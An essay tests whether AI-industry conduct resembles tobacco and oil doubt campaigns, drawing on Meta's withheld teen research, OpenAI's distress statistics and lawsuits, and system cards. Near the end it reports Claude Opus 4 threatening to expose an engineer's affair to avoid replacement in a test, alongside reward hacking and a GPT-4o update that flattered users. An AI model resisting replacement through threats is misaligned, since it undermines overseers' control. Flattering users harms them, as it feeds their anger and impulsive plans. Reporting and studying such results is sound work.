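# How far AI industry influence tactics resemble historical doubt campaigns

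## What a doubt campaign is and how an industry can be tested for one

A doubt campaign is an organised effort by an industry to make evidence of harm look unsettled, so as to delay regulation or liability. Cigarette makers ran the best-documented one during roughly the second half of the twentieth century, and oil companies ran another about climate change. Policymakers now ask whether AI companies are doing the same. In 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues compared the tobacco and oil cases with the companies that build the most capable AI models in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which California's governor had requested. They drew lessons about transparency, but added that they did not mean to suggest that AI companies share the older industries' motives. Judging how close the resemblance is requires a fairly exact account of what the cigarette makers did.

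### The tobacco case

In the early 1950s several large studies linked smoking to lung cancer. In December 1953 the heads of the major American cigarette companies, except Liggett, met at the Plaza Hotel in New York to decide how to respond. Accounts disagree on the day, probably because there were two meetings. Trinity College's *Fake News* dates the executives' own meeting to the 14th and their meeting with the public relations firm Hill & Knowlton to the 15th. According to the firm's memos from that month, which PBS's *A Council of War* quotes, the executives wanted a campaign that was "entirely 'pro cigarette' in nature", and the firm classed the link with cancer as "a serious problem of public relations".

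The firm's founder, John Hill, had given up smoking a decade earlier for health reasons. Brandt's *How a PR Firm Helped Establish America's Cigarette Century* recounts that Hill and his colleagues thought it shortsighted to attack researchers personally or to issue blanket assurances of safety. Hill also distrusted advertising, because the public knew that advertisers were self-interested but regarded scientists as disinterested. So his staff looked for scientists who already doubted the link between smoking and cancer, distrusted statistics, or had another theory of what causes cancer. Hill also insisted that the companies present a united front on health while still competing for customers.

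This led to the Tobacco Industry Research Committee, which Hill & Knowlton ran from one floor below its own offices in the Empire State Building. According to TobaccoTactics' *Tobacco Industry Research Committee*, the committee began in January 1954 with an advertisement, the "Frank Statement", in 448 newspapers reaching some 43 million people. In it the companies said that lung cancer had many possible causes, that the authorities did not agree on one, and that there was no proof cigarettes were among them. They also promised to fund research under independent scientists, and reported spending more than $300 million on it over about forty years. But in 1959 the committee's scientific director listed its research areas as heredity, infection, nutrition, hormones, nervous strain and environmental factors, and in 1963 the industry's own lawyers described most of the work as "not designed to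 specifically test the anti-cigarette theory".

The best-known phrase in this history came later, in a 1969 proposal by someone at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson to put defensive text into cigarette advertisements. "Doubt is our product," the author wrote, because doubt was the best means of competing with the "body of fact" in the public's mind and a way to establish a controversy. SourceWatch's *Smoking and Health Proposal* reproduces the passage along with a less often quoted line, in which the author hopes that a controversy will let the company "put across the real facts about smoking and health". The memo is stronger evidence of the proposed method than of what its author privately believed.

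Operation Berkshire is the better source on what the tobacco companies privately believed. *Operation Berkshire* (Francey and Chapman, 2000) reconstructs the scheme from files that a legal settlement had obliged the companies to post online. In December 1976 Tony Garrett, the chairman of Imperial Tobacco in Britain, telephoned the president of Philip Morris International to propose that the big companies meet discreetly and agree on a limit to their voluntary concessions. Governments that wanted more would have to legislate. Garrett feared that otherwise companies and countries would fall one by one. The executives met in June 1977 at a country house near Bath, and seven companies took part in the scheme. Philip Morris and British American Tobacco had written the position paper, in which they refused to accept that smoking had been shown to cause disease.

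Seven weeks later the companies' working party on medical research nearly broke down. The three British delegates accepted that smoking directly caused a number of diseases. The delegates from Philip Morris and R J Reynolds answered that a statistical association could not establish causality, and their view largely prevailed in the group's report. In March 1978 a note-taker at a British American Tobacco research conference recorded that the case against smoking had "long ceased to be an area for scientific controversy". The industry did not change its public position, and by 1981 it had 28 national manufacturers' associations to spread it. The damaging statements are the companies' own, though Francey and Chapman, who quote them, were not neutral, since both belonged to the side suing the industry in Australia, Francey as counsel.

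American courts came to a similar view. In 1999 the government sued the manufacturers under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO). The Department of Justice's *Litigation Against Tobacco Companies* dates the start of the trial to September 2004 and the judgment to August 2006. Judge Gladys Kessler found that for more than 50 years the defendants had "lied, misrepresented and deceived the American public", according to PBS's *Judge Finds Big Tobacco Guilty of Racketeering Conspiracy*. Philip Morris told reporters that neither the law nor the trial evidence supported the ruling (Los Angeles Times, *Big Tobacco Is Guilty of Conspiracy*). On appeal, the D.C. Circuit upheld the manufacturers' liability and narrowed some of the remedies in *United States v. Philip Morris USA, Inc* (2009).

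### Oil, and the books about the pattern

Oil companies did much the same. In 1968 the Stanford Research Institute, in a report for the American Petroleum Institute (API), the industry's trade association, linked rising carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and possibly melting ice caps. John Laurmann, an engineer at Stanford University, later warned an API task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months after that warning, in 1980, API published a booklet, *Two Energy Futures: A National Choice for the 80s*. According to Bommasani and colleagues, it presented fossil fuels as having a bright future and mischaracterised scientists' opinions to make the climate risk look small. Bommasani and colleagues call the companies' internal evidence conclusive. That seems too strong for Laurmann's briefing, which was an outside expert's forecast that the task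 force heard but may not have believed. ExxonMobil is harder to excuse, because its own researchers modelled future warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company publicly treated such projections as speculative.

Much of the vocabulary for describing doubt campaigns comes from the epidemiologist David Michaels and the historians Naomi Oreskes and Erik Conway. In *Doubt Is Their Product* (2008), Michaels described the consultants whom manufacturers hire to dispute one study after another, and in *The Triumph of Doubt* (2020) he covered the same practice in disputes over opioids, sugar and concussions in American football. Oreskes and Conway, in *Merchants of Doubt* (2010), traced a handful of physicists who contested the science on tobacco, acid rain, the ozone hole and global warming in turn. The sociologist Reiner Grundmann objected that they write as though policy would follow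 once people understood the science, which seldom happens in politics. By the same reasoning, slow lawmaking on AI is not in itself a sign that a company has slowed it.

Tobacco companies may not have been the first to use these methods. *Social Studies of Science and denialism* (2026) follows the usual view that cigarette makers created a playbook which others adopted. *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025) credits the sugar industry with inventing many of the methods, which then passed to tobacco in the 1950s. The order of invention matters little for a comparison with AI, because a company can arrive at these methods without copying anyone. Any firm whose product may do harm has a reason to prefer that the question of harm stay unsettled.

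### Four tactics

Researchers at the University of Bath have sorted the tobacco industry's efforts to influence science into five strategies. According to TobaccoTactics' *Influencing Science*, companies skewed which studies scientists carried out and published, distorted how people read the results, spread favourable messages through third parties, pushed for evidence rules that suited them, and tried to appear scientifically credible. Saloojee and Dagli's *Tobacco industry tactics for resisting public policy on health* also lists tactics outside science, such as funding political parties, using front groups and corrupting officials. Four tactics bear most directly on AI.

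Playing down known harm is the central tactic of a doubt campaign, and the tobacco companies' Frank Statement is the model for it. The tactic rarely requires a flat denial. The companies mostly said that the harm was still unproved, which is harder to refute.

A sponsor can fund friendly research without falsifying anything. It can pay for work on other causes of the harm, as the tobacco committee did, or practise selective publication, sharing the studies that suit it and holding back the rest.

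Making safety the user's responsibility became a prominent tactic when smokers sued tobacco companies. The historian Robert Proctor, whose 2007 talk is the subject of Medical Xpress' *Tobacco companies obstructed science, history professor says*, summed up the defence as the claim that everyone always knew smoking was bad but no one had proof, so if you started in 1962 and later fell ill, you had "only yourself to blame". Yet the industry had spent those years telling the same smokers that the question was open.

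Tobacco companies often cooperated in order to delay regulation. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* (2025) cites a 1989 planning document, prepared for a large British tobacco company, as evidence that the companies knew voluntary agreements on labelling and marketing were ineffective. They promoted these agreements anyway, to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments. Their programmes against youth smoking had the same purpose, and researchers found that these programmes had no effect or increased smoking among the young. Companies also sought weak laws in place of strong ones, as well as preemption, in which a higher level of government bars lower levels from making or enforcing their own rules on a subject.

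### What a doubt campaign is not

All four tactics have innocent versions. Companies fund plenty of sound research, and a legislature that waits for better evidence sometimes writes a better law. So the presence of these tactics doesn't prove that an industry is running a doubt campaign, and a test has to distinguish such a campaign from three similar things.

One is ordinary lobbying. American law protects attempts to persuade the legislature or the executive, even self-serving ones. A company may give lawmakers in many states the same ready-made text, known as a model bill. It may give money to a super PAC, a political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections if it does not coordinate with candidates. It may also practise regulatory entrepreneurship, which means building a business whose success depends on changing the law, and growing it before the law settles. The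 D.C. Circuit has held that the protection does not cover fraud or deliberate misrepresentation, which can include a partly true statement if the speaker means it to create a false belief.

Honest scientific disagreement is harder to distinguish from a doubt campaign, because the two can look identical from outside. In the 1977 working party, the delegates who denied that statistics could establish causality may have been sincere. If each company had published what its own scientists thought, the public would have seen a real but lopsided dispute. Instead the companies promoted one agreed position, including those whose own delegates had rejected it. An honest sceptic says the same thing in private as in public, and can usually say what evidence would settle the matter.

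Regulatory capture is a condition of government in which rules or regulators serve the regulated industry instead of the public, whereas a doubt campaign is something companies do. An industry can spread doubt for decades without capturing any regulator, and it can capture a regulator while admitting every danger of its product, for instance by helping to write safety rules that only the largest firms can afford to follow.

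### Three tests

The cigarette makers stood out because they knew smoking was harmful, denied it, and coordinated their denials. The same three elements can be used to test another industry, and the tobacco litigation shows what kind of evidence can establish each one.

*Did the company know of the harm?* To decide this, the D.C. Circuit looked at the state of mind of the officers and employees who made, ordered or approved a statement. Direct proof of a state of mind is rare, and the court allowed inference from circumstances, including a pattern of company research that pointed to one conclusion. The degree of knowledge also varies. API's task force had heard a warning, ExxonMobil's scientists had produced one, and the British tobacco delegates accepted that the harm was real. AI harms have to be tested separately, because a company can know about some and be sincerely unsure about others.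 In 2025, Bommasani and colleagues counted scams, bias and privacy violations among the harms with established evidence, and loss of human control among those where the evidence was growing but still unclear.

*Did it say otherwise in public?* The public statement must concern the same harm, and the company must already have known of that harm when it made the statement. The statement must also matter, which the court judged by asking whether a reasonable person would think the subject important to a decision. Opposing a law is not enough. Many AI developers publish system cards, which report tests, risks and failures of a model they release. A developer that describes a danger in a system card and then lobbies against a bill about it may be acting selfishly, but it has not contradicted itself about the facts.

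*Was the effort organised across companies?* The court required common purpose, organisation and continuity for a RICO enterprise, and it accepted that close relationships, together with other circumstantial evidence, could point to a conspiracy. Matching talking points are weak evidence of organisation, because firms with similar interests often say similar things without coordinating. An agreed position paper, like the one at Operation Berkshire, is much stronger evidence. A company that meets only the first two tests has deceived the public on its own, which is serious but is not an industry doubt campaign.

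A doubt campaign can meet the tests even if it fails. The fraud laws in the tobacco case punish a scheme whether or not it works, and an AI company that failed to stop a bill could still have run a doubt campaign.

This evidence is hard to get. Most of what the public knows about the tobacco industry comes from lawsuits, particularly from discovery, the stage at which each side must hand over relevant internal documents. Even then, eleven Philip Morris executives broke the court's order to preserve documents, and the judge fined the company $2.75 million. Nothing on the scale of the tobacco archive exists for AI. On the first test, then, the only fair verdict will often be "not shown", which does not mean the industry is innocent.

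### Whose campaign?

"The AI industry" covers AI developers (companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta that build and sell large general-purpose models) and the platforms, chipmakers, investors and trade groups whose income depends on AI. Their interests differ. A chipmaker gains from almost any growth in computing, whoever builds the models. A developer that lets anyone download its models could lose more from rules on distribution than one that keeps them on its own servers. Google and Meta also run large advertising businesses, which have their own harms and lawsuits. Some developers also publicise dangers that a cigarette maker would have hidden. In an April 2025 system card, OpenAI reported that its models were close to giving novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. Several developers go further and warn of existential risk, the possibility that AI causes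 human extinction or permanent loss of human control.

The tobacco companies did not all act alike either. Liggett stayed away from the Plaza Hotel meeting, and the British firms privately disagreed with the Americans about causation. RICO requires a pattern of wrongdoing by each defendant, and AI companies should likewise be assessed individually. If Meta's files showed that it had hidden findings about its social networks, that would be evidence about Meta but not about Anthropic, which runs no social network. A trade group's message can be evidence about several companies because its members pay for it, though it would still matter which of them had seen it and agreed.

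## Meta's internal research on social media harm and its public statements

Among technology companies, Meta has come closest to repeating what the cigarette makers did, and its case is the best documented. The company, called Facebook until late 2021, owns Facebook and Instagram and employs social scientists to study how both products affect their users. It kept many of their results private, but some became public through a leak in 2021 and others through lawsuits.

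The fullest collection of the internal evidence is *Plaintiffs' Corrected Omnibus Opposition to Defendants' Motions for Summary Judgment* (2025), a brief that American school districts filed against Meta, TikTok, Snap and Google in a federal court in California. The districts' lawyers chose the quotations to persuade a judge. Carrier Management reported that the underlying documents were not public at the time. Meta had asked the court to strike them, though it said it objected only to how much the plaintiffs wanted to unseal.

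### The Instagram surveys

In 2017, according to the school districts' brief, Meta staff listed increased anxiety among the known negative effects of Facebook, or of social media in general, on teenagers. Around the same time, a senior Instagram researcher with a doctorate in social psychology recommended that the company "alert people to the effect that the product has on their brain" and give them more control over it, but Meta issued no such warning.

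In May and October 2019, the company surveyed 30,000 Instagram users about bad experiences on the platform. Teenagers reported significantly more of them than adults in 11 of the 18 problem areas. Another study, of users aged 13 to 17, included a survey of 2,503 people. One in five teenagers said Instagram made them feel worse about themselves. Among teenagers who had felt unattractive, 41 percent said the feeling started on Instagram, as did 6 percent of those who had felt they wanted to kill themselves.

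The 6 percent is a share of the teenagers who had such thoughts, not of all teenagers. Respondents were also giving their own opinion of what caused their feelings, and they may have overestimated or underestimated Instagram's effect. A survey of this kind cannot separate teenagers whom Instagram makes unhappy from unhappy teenagers who spend more time on Instagram. But it did show Meta that many of its youngest users thought the product was hurting them. Some of the company's researchers made a stronger claim in their summary of a survey of 22,410 users, writing that "we make body image issues worse for 1 in 3 teen girls".

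Meta did not publish the 2019 surveys, which became public in 2021 when Frances Haugen, a former product manager, gave internal documents to Congress and the press. Meta responded by releasing annotated versions of the slides, which the districts' lawyers describe as an effort to play down the conclusions. The researchers were furious, and one said Meta was "throwing us under the bus and making us sound incompetent". Another employee understood why the company had to "defend against the causal claim externally", but asked why it struggled, even internally, to take responsibility for bad experiences it could do more to limit.

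That second employee was right on both points. Meta had good grounds to object when critics treated the surveys as proof of causation, but the objection didn't address the complaint that users were having bad experiences the company could reduce. By the time Meta raised this objection, it had already started and dropped an experiment that could have tested for causation directly.

### Project Mercury

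Meta's researchers designed the experiment with the survey firm Nielsen in late 2019, under the code name Project Mercury. They planned to ask randomly chosen people to stop using Facebook and Instagram for a month, then compare them with a group who kept using them as usual. Random selection makes the two groups alike on average, so a later difference in mood would probably come from stopping. The team would combine surveys, Meta's usage logs and data from participants' phones to measure political polarisation, news consumption, well-being and daily social contact. They described it as one of the company's first causal studies of its effect on people's lives, and considered the design "of much higher quality" than outside research.

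Meta first ran a pilot. According to slides from September 2020, people who stopped using Facebook for a week reported less depression, anxiety, loneliness and social comparison (judging oneself against others). The sentence that the districts' lawyers quote does not give the size of the effect.

Meta then halted the project, saying the "existing media narrative around the company" had biased participants' responses. Nick Clegg, who ran the company's public policy, questioned whether media conditioning could explain the whole effect. A staff member wrote that the Nielsen study "does show causal impact on social comparison".

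In the best-known message in the file, an employee asked whether it would "look like tobacco companies doing research and knowing cigs were bad" if the results were bad, Meta did not publish them, and they leaked. The employee was asking how a hypothetical situation would look and did not claim that Facebook was as harmful as cigarettes, although news coverage has treated the message as close to a confession. But Meta did go on to withhold the results, as the employee had foreseen.

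US senators asked Meta whether it could determine if increased use of its platform among teenage girls had "any correlation with increased signs of depression". In December 2020 Meta answered "No", and it gave the same answer about anxiety.

The districts' lawyers call this a lie and cite Mercury as proof. Mercury alone doesn't prove it, because the senators asked about teenage girls and the quoted pilot result concerns Facebook users in general. But the senators asked only whether Meta was *able* to find a correlation, which is much easier than showing cause. Mercury's design shows that Meta could match usage logs to survey answers. In 2018 it had already surveyed 5,793 people about Instagram and found that age and gender were the strongest statistical predictors of negative social comparison. Meta could therefore have checked the correlation the senators had in mind, so a flat "No" was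 misleading at best.

That same month, one of Meta's data scientists wrote internally that there were "reasons to worry about self-control and use of our products". A colleague with a doctorate in neuroscience replied that some users were clearly addicted and that the rewards drawing them back resembled a slot machine's. According to the brief, Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, denied to Congress weeks later that the company profits from creating addictive products. This contradiction is weaker than the one over the Senate answers, because Zuckerberg may not have shared the two employees' views and people use "addictive" loosely.

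Meta kept studying teenagers after the leak, but more warily. In 2023, after senior leaders resolved what the company called a legal escalation, it began following 4,000 U.S. teenagers over a school year. In the early results, 37 percent reported using Instagram inattentively, for instance out of habit, and 28 percent had trouble controlling their use. One employee asked colleagues not to give the study a cute acronym, because it would make the study sound "more interesting when/if it leaks". According to the districts' lawyers, Meta has never published the results.

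### Meta's reply, and the experiments that test it

Meta's spokesman, Andy Stone, said the company stopped Mercury because its method was flawed. He said the lawsuit relied on "cherry-picked quotes and misinformed opinions", and that for over a decade Meta had listened to parents, researched the issues that matter most and made real changes to protect teenagers. He later argued on social media, Firstpost reported, that Mercury had found only that people who thought Facebook was bad for them felt better without it, much as earlier public studies had. Meta's position, then, is that Mercury was a pilot that failed to remove expectation effects, and that correlational surveys like the ones Haugen disclosed do not show causation.

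An expectation effect is a change that people report because they expect it. People who give up Facebook for a study know they have done so, whereas patients in a drug trial can take a placebo without knowing it. Someone who has read for years that Facebook makes people miserable may well report feeling better after a week away, whether or not anything has changed.

Researchers can reduce this problem, though not remove it. Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025), in *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State*, describe the largest experiment of this kind, run before the 2020 US election with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. They offered 27 percent of the participants $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and the rest, the control group, $25 to stay off for only the first week. Everyone therefore believed they were taking part in a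 study about quitting, and the two groups differed only in how long they quit and how much they earned. At the end of the six weeks, when the control group had been back on the platform for five, the researchers asked participants how often they had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks.

People who left Facebook for the full six weeks scored 0.060 standard deviations better than the control group, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to roughly the 52nd percentile. The Instagram gain was 0.041, and it lost statistical significance once the researchers corrected for the many other outcomes they were testing. It came mainly from women under 25, though the researchers had not planned that subgroup analysis in advance. The average psychological treatment improves emotional state by 0.27 standard deviations, according to an analysis that Allcott and colleagues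 cite.

Smaller trials have produced conflicting results. *Reducing Social Media Use Decreases Depression Symptoms*, which pools a number of them, gives an average effect of 0.28 on depression symptoms, a much larger figure that still counts as small by the usual convention. When the two groups were analysed separately, the effect was significant for people who cut down but not for people who quit. *Restricting social networking site use for one week produces varied effects* lists several experiments that found no effect. In one of them, people who gave up Instagram for a week felt better than before, but so did the control group, who had kept using it, so the improvement could not be attributed to the break.

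However, weak results in such trials don't show that social media is harmless. Felton (2026), in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*, points out that the trials measure the wrong thing for the argument about teenagers. Participants are usually adults who quit for a few weeks after years of use, while nearly everyone they know stays online. Critics of social media worry about children who join young, use it for years, and grow up among friends who do the same. A girl who quits alone may lose touch with her friends and still absorb the habits they picked up online, so a trial of individuals could understate the harm. Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005 is closer to the right test. A study that Allcott and colleagues discuss found that it worsened students' mental health, although Facebook then had no news feed.

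Meta's reply is therefore partly sound. Expectation effects are a weakness of a one-week pilot, and the best later experiment found only a very small effect in the same direction. Stone seems to have meant his remark about the earlier studies to help the company, but if Mercury agreed with published research, Meta had less reason to dismiss it.

The timing also counts against Meta. The slides reporting Mercury's result date from September 2020, and the experiment by Allcott and colleagues began taking people off Facebook and Instagram on 23 September. Some of its co-authors were Meta employees, so the company already had researchers using a design that reduced expectation effects and could have redone Mercury the same way. But a company determined to hide this kind of evidence is unlikely to have joined a study with outside academics in which it had no power to block publication, even one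 mainly about politics.

### The verdicts and the settlement

American courts began to reach decisions in 2026. In March, a New Mexico jury ordered Meta to pay $375 million for misrepresenting the safety of Instagram and Facebook, according to MediaPost's *Meta Found Liable For Violating New Mexico Consumer Protection Law* (2026). The same month, a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent and awarded a young woman $6 million, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial Testing Claims Social Media Caused Depression* (2026). The New Mexico verdict matters more for the comparison with tobacco because it concerned deception, although the Los Angeles one drew on the same worries about addiction. A company can be negligent, meaning that it failed to take reasonable care, without deceiving anyone.

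In August the New Mexico judge went further and ruled that Meta was a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms a whole community. The judge ordered the company to pay an additional $567 million for treatment and prevention programmes, as reported in *Court orders Meta to pay an additional $567 million in New Mexico* (Moon, 2026). The judge compared the platforms to factories and the psychological harm to children to their pollution, according to WPLG's *A New Mexico judge ordered new child safeguards for Meta* (2026). This is arguably a better comparison than cigarettes, because a factory can make something useful and a court can order it to clean up without closing it.

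A group of states brought the largest case in 2023, and it went to trial in Oakland, California, on 18 August. *Meta Agrees to $17 Billion Settlement In Social Media Addiction Lawsuit* (Maxwell, 2026) reports that the case could have cost Meta up to $1.4 trillion and put Zuckerberg on the stand. Meta settled on 26 August for up to $17.1 billion with 47 states, the District of Columbia and three territories. It denied the allegations and admitted no wrongdoing. The total is up to $18 billion when further agreements are counted.

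About $12 billion of the settlement is guaranteed. The remaining $5 billion or so depends on whether TikTok, YouTube and Snap accept similar duties and payments (Bansal and Hendrix, 2026, *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement*). Users under 18 get a default limit of two hours a day and a block from midnight to 6 a.m., which only a parent can lift, and Meta must stop showing them like counts. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026) also lists an injunction against further misleading statements about safety features.

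The federal judge soon approved the settlement with 29 states, according to Law360's *Meta Judge Quickly OKs $17B Deal Over Social Media Harms*. She first questioned the lawyers about its details and raised concerns about how Meta was handling attorney-client privilege, which lets a company keep its legal advice secret. The other states presumably need approval from their own courts.

Meta's settlement, which several commentators called social media's "Big Tobacco moment", provides for much less public disclosure than the tobacco companies had to make. They had to post their internal files online. Meta's settlement gives an independent auditor access to internal documents and data, but the states apparently have to keep the audit reports confidential. By settling nine days into the trial, Meta also avoided a verdict on whether it had misled the public in the states that were suing.

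On 21 October, a judge ordered Meta to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving Facebook users about privacy (Schuettler, 2026, *Meta ordered to pay New Mexico $25 billion for deceiving users*). The case concerned the Cambridge Analytica scandal, in which a political consultancy obtained data from about 87 million profiles, not mental health. The jury rejected a further claim that Facebook had made false statements about removing harmful content, and Meta says it will appeal. On 30 October, lawyers for a teenager in the second Los Angeles trial announced that Meta had settled with her. Meta had settled with the other plaintiff days earlier, so Snap is the only remaining defendant. Thousands of other lawsuits against social media companies are still pending.

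### How Meta fares on the three tests

Meta meets the first test, knowledge of the harm, but only for a modest version of it. By the end of 2019 it knew that many teenagers blamed Instagram for making them feel worse, and a year later it had a randomised pilot suggesting that Facebook also made people feel worse. It did not know how large the effect was, and researchers still disagree about that. The British tobacco delegates of 1977, who accepted that smoking caused disease, had far less room for doubt. ABC News' *Meta ordered to pay $567M by New Mexico court* (2026) reports the judge's conclusion that Meta helped fuel the state's youth mental health crisis, but that ruling is not evidence of what Meta's staff believed in 2020.

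The evidence that Meta said otherwise in public is stronger. Its answers to the Senate covered the same subject as its earlier research and went to people deciding whether to regulate. A jury in New Mexico has also found that the company misrepresented the safety of its products. The federal case adds less than its size suggests, because before the trial the judge declined to rule on any particular statement. Neither side had told her which ones the states were relying on.

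The timing of Meta's doubts about its own data is suspicious. Its researchers praised Mercury's design while they were planning the study, but the company rejected it after the pilot produced unwelcome results. An honest sceptic would have raised the problem of media influence before seeing the results, or run a better version of the study afterwards. However, pilots exist partly to expose faults that nobody noticed at the planning stage, so Meta's doubts may still have been honest.

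The case looks least like tobacco in how far the companies coordinated. The school districts accuse Meta, TikTok, Snap and YouTube of misrepresentations, but they set out each company's conduct separately. They also allege that the platforms tried to pay child-focused organisations to defend their products. TikTok, for example, sponsored the National PTA, an association of parents and teachers, and its staff boasted that the group would "do whatever we want". Companies with similar problems can each adopt this tactic without a joint plan. The case shows nothing like Operation Berkshire's agreed limit on concessions. Meta has now made large concessions on its own and will pay more if its rivals follow.

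So Meta probably misled the public about harm it had good reason to suspect, but the evidence does not show an industry doubt campaign.

### What carries over to AI

Meta develops AI as well as running social media platforms, but its research on teenagers was about feeds, likes and beauty filters. Software that ranks posts is AI in a broad sense, but it is not a general-purpose model.

The findings are relevant to how far to trust Meta's assurances about its AI products. When the privacy ruling came out in October, Nidhi Hegde of the American Economic Liberties Project, which campaigns for tougher enforcement against corporations, pointed out that Meta was encouraging people to trust its AI assistant, Muse, with their bank accounts and medical information. That is a fair reason to ask for evidence, but it doesn't indicate that Meta is hiding research on Muse.

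For other AI developers, the case mainly shows how long such evidence can take to surface. Six years passed between the 2019 surveys and the districts' brief, and the public learned of the surveys earlier only because an employee disclosed them. Lawsuits over chatbots may make other companies' internal files public in the same way. But Meta had such files because it had studied its users. The districts had to accuse Snap partly of "willful blindness", meaning that it avoided finding out. An AI developer's lawyers could unfortunately conclude that it is safer not to study harm at all.

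Outside researchers can fill some of that gap. *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction* (2026) applied the same kind of experiment to AI, with a target of 625 participants. The researchers paid one group $80, or $40 a week, to stop using AI, and paid the control group for what works out to a single day. Allcott and colleagues had used a similar method to guard against expectation effects. People who stopped using AI became less lonely and spent more time with others. The researchers chose the sample size to detect effects of 0.3 or more, five times the Facebook effect in the larger study, so they could easily have missed a harm as small as Facebook's. A bigger trial would need more volunteers and more money, but not access to any company's internal documents.

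## What AI developers disclose and play down about harm from their products

Meta's findings about its users' well-being became public through a leak and a lawsuit. OpenAI, by contrast, published figures about ChatGPT users in distress on its own website, so it has not hidden that such users exist. It is less clear whether AI developers tell the public what they know soon enough, and in terms that let outsiders judge how serious the harm is. The answer varies considerably by type of harm.

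### ChatGPT users in distress

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates that about 0.07 percent of the people who use ChatGPT in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania. About 0.15 percent have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15 percent show signs of heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. The groups overlap. OpenAI called conversations about psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking "extremely rare", which is true as a share. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that month that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users, and Windows Central's *OpenAI's staggering mental health crisis revealed* calculated that 0.07 percent of them is about 560,000 people. By the same arithmetic, the suicide figure is about 1.2 million people a week.

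These are estimates of distress among users, not of harm that ChatGPT caused. Many of these people would have been unwell anyway. OpenAI also warned that its detection methods wrongly flag some people, because stricter methods would miss too many real cases.

OpenAI's figures on how ChatGPT replied are more useful for judging harm. The company tested its models on sets of more than 1,000 difficult conversations, chosen because they were likely to go wrong. On psychosis, mania and similar symptoms, the GPT-5 version of August 2025 met OpenAI's own standard 27 percent of the time, and the October version 92 percent. On suicide and self-harm the score rose from 77 to 91 percent, and on emotional reliance from 50 to 97 percent. Because the test conversations were unusually difficult, the August model's 73 percent failure rate on psychosis and mania does not apply to ordinary use. OpenAI did not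 disclose the rate for ordinary use. It reported only that substandard replies in real conversations had fallen by 65 to 80 percent, which could mean a fall from one in ten or from one in a thousand. It also published the August model's poor score when it had a much better one to announce.

Earlier that year OpenAI had withdrawn a faulty update to another model, GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default. The update, released on 25 April 2025, flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version three days later. In a post that May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*, it explained that the update had done well in automated tests and in trials with users, but that some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It released the update despite the testers' vague internal warning,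 then disclosed the warning within about a week and called the release the wrong decision.

### What the states allege

Florida sued several OpenAI companies and Altman personally on 1 June, in the Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026). Attorney General James Uthmeier said that OpenAI had suppressed internal safety warnings and deceived users about the product's dangers, Fortune (2026) reported. The state treats ChatGPT as a defective product and cites a mass shooting at Florida State University, according to The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally*. Earlier in the year, Kentucky had sued another chatbot company, Character.AI. Bloomberg Government's *Kentucky Lawsuit Offers Blueprint for States to Sue AI Chatbots* (2026) calls that suit the first state action against an AI chatbot. By June, more than 20 lawsuits were pending against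 OpenAI alone, according to Stan's *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (2026).

Eight more state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October. According to Tech Policy Press' *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026), they allege that the company falsely presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children. They say the chatbot encouraged delusions, gave dangerous medical advice, and aided or failed to discourage suicide and violence.

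OpenAI answered the October suits by citing its "industry-leading age-specific protections" and saying it wanted to work with the states on industry-wide policies. It had announced some of its safeguards a year earlier. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) describes a plan to route conversations showing acute distress to slower reasoning models, which OpenAI said apply its safety rules more consistently, and to consult more than 90 physicians in 30 countries. The company has also argued in private suits that users misused the product.

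OpenAI has acknowledged that many people in crisis talk to ChatGPT, that its models have sometimes answered them badly, and that the company once released an update despite testers' unease. The states have yet to prove that ChatGPT caused particular deaths or acts of violence. To support the comparison with tobacco, they would also have to prove that executives said things they knew at the time to be false. A general promise of safety followed by a tragedy does not prove that.

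Internal documents could supply this evidence. On 12 June, New York's attorney general subpoenaed OpenAI on behalf of 42 states (Harvey, 2026, *42 States Subpoena OpenAI, Days After Its Trillion-Dollar IPO Filing*). The states want internal documents about the safety of minors and the handling of consumer data, among other subjects (Miller, 2026, *US state AGs' probe into ChatGPT adds to growing legal pressure*). OpenAI said that it took their concerns seriously and promised to respond "constructively" (Fortune, 2026). If the files contain the suppressed warnings that Florida describes, OpenAI could meet the first two tests for a doubt campaign. The files could instead show that OpenAI debated risks internally and fixed the problems it found.

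### What a system card reports

Developers are much more forthcoming about what their models do in tests. Most of this information appears in system cards, and Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 is one of the fuller examples. Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) describes safety tests the company ran before release, including tests of how the models handled requests that break its usage policy. The company also checked for "reward hacking", which means getting a good score by exploiting a flaw in the grading instead of doing the task. For the first time, it also searched in detail for misalignment, meaning signs that a model was pursuing aims its developer did not intend. In one fictional scenario, Claude Opus 4 learned that an engineer was about to replace it, and in most runs it threatened to reveal the engineer's affair. Journalists reported this result, as Anthropic must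 have expected.

System cards are weaker evidence about harm to users. A company writes the card around the time of release, from tests it largely chose itself, so the card cannot cover the effects of millions of people using the model for months.

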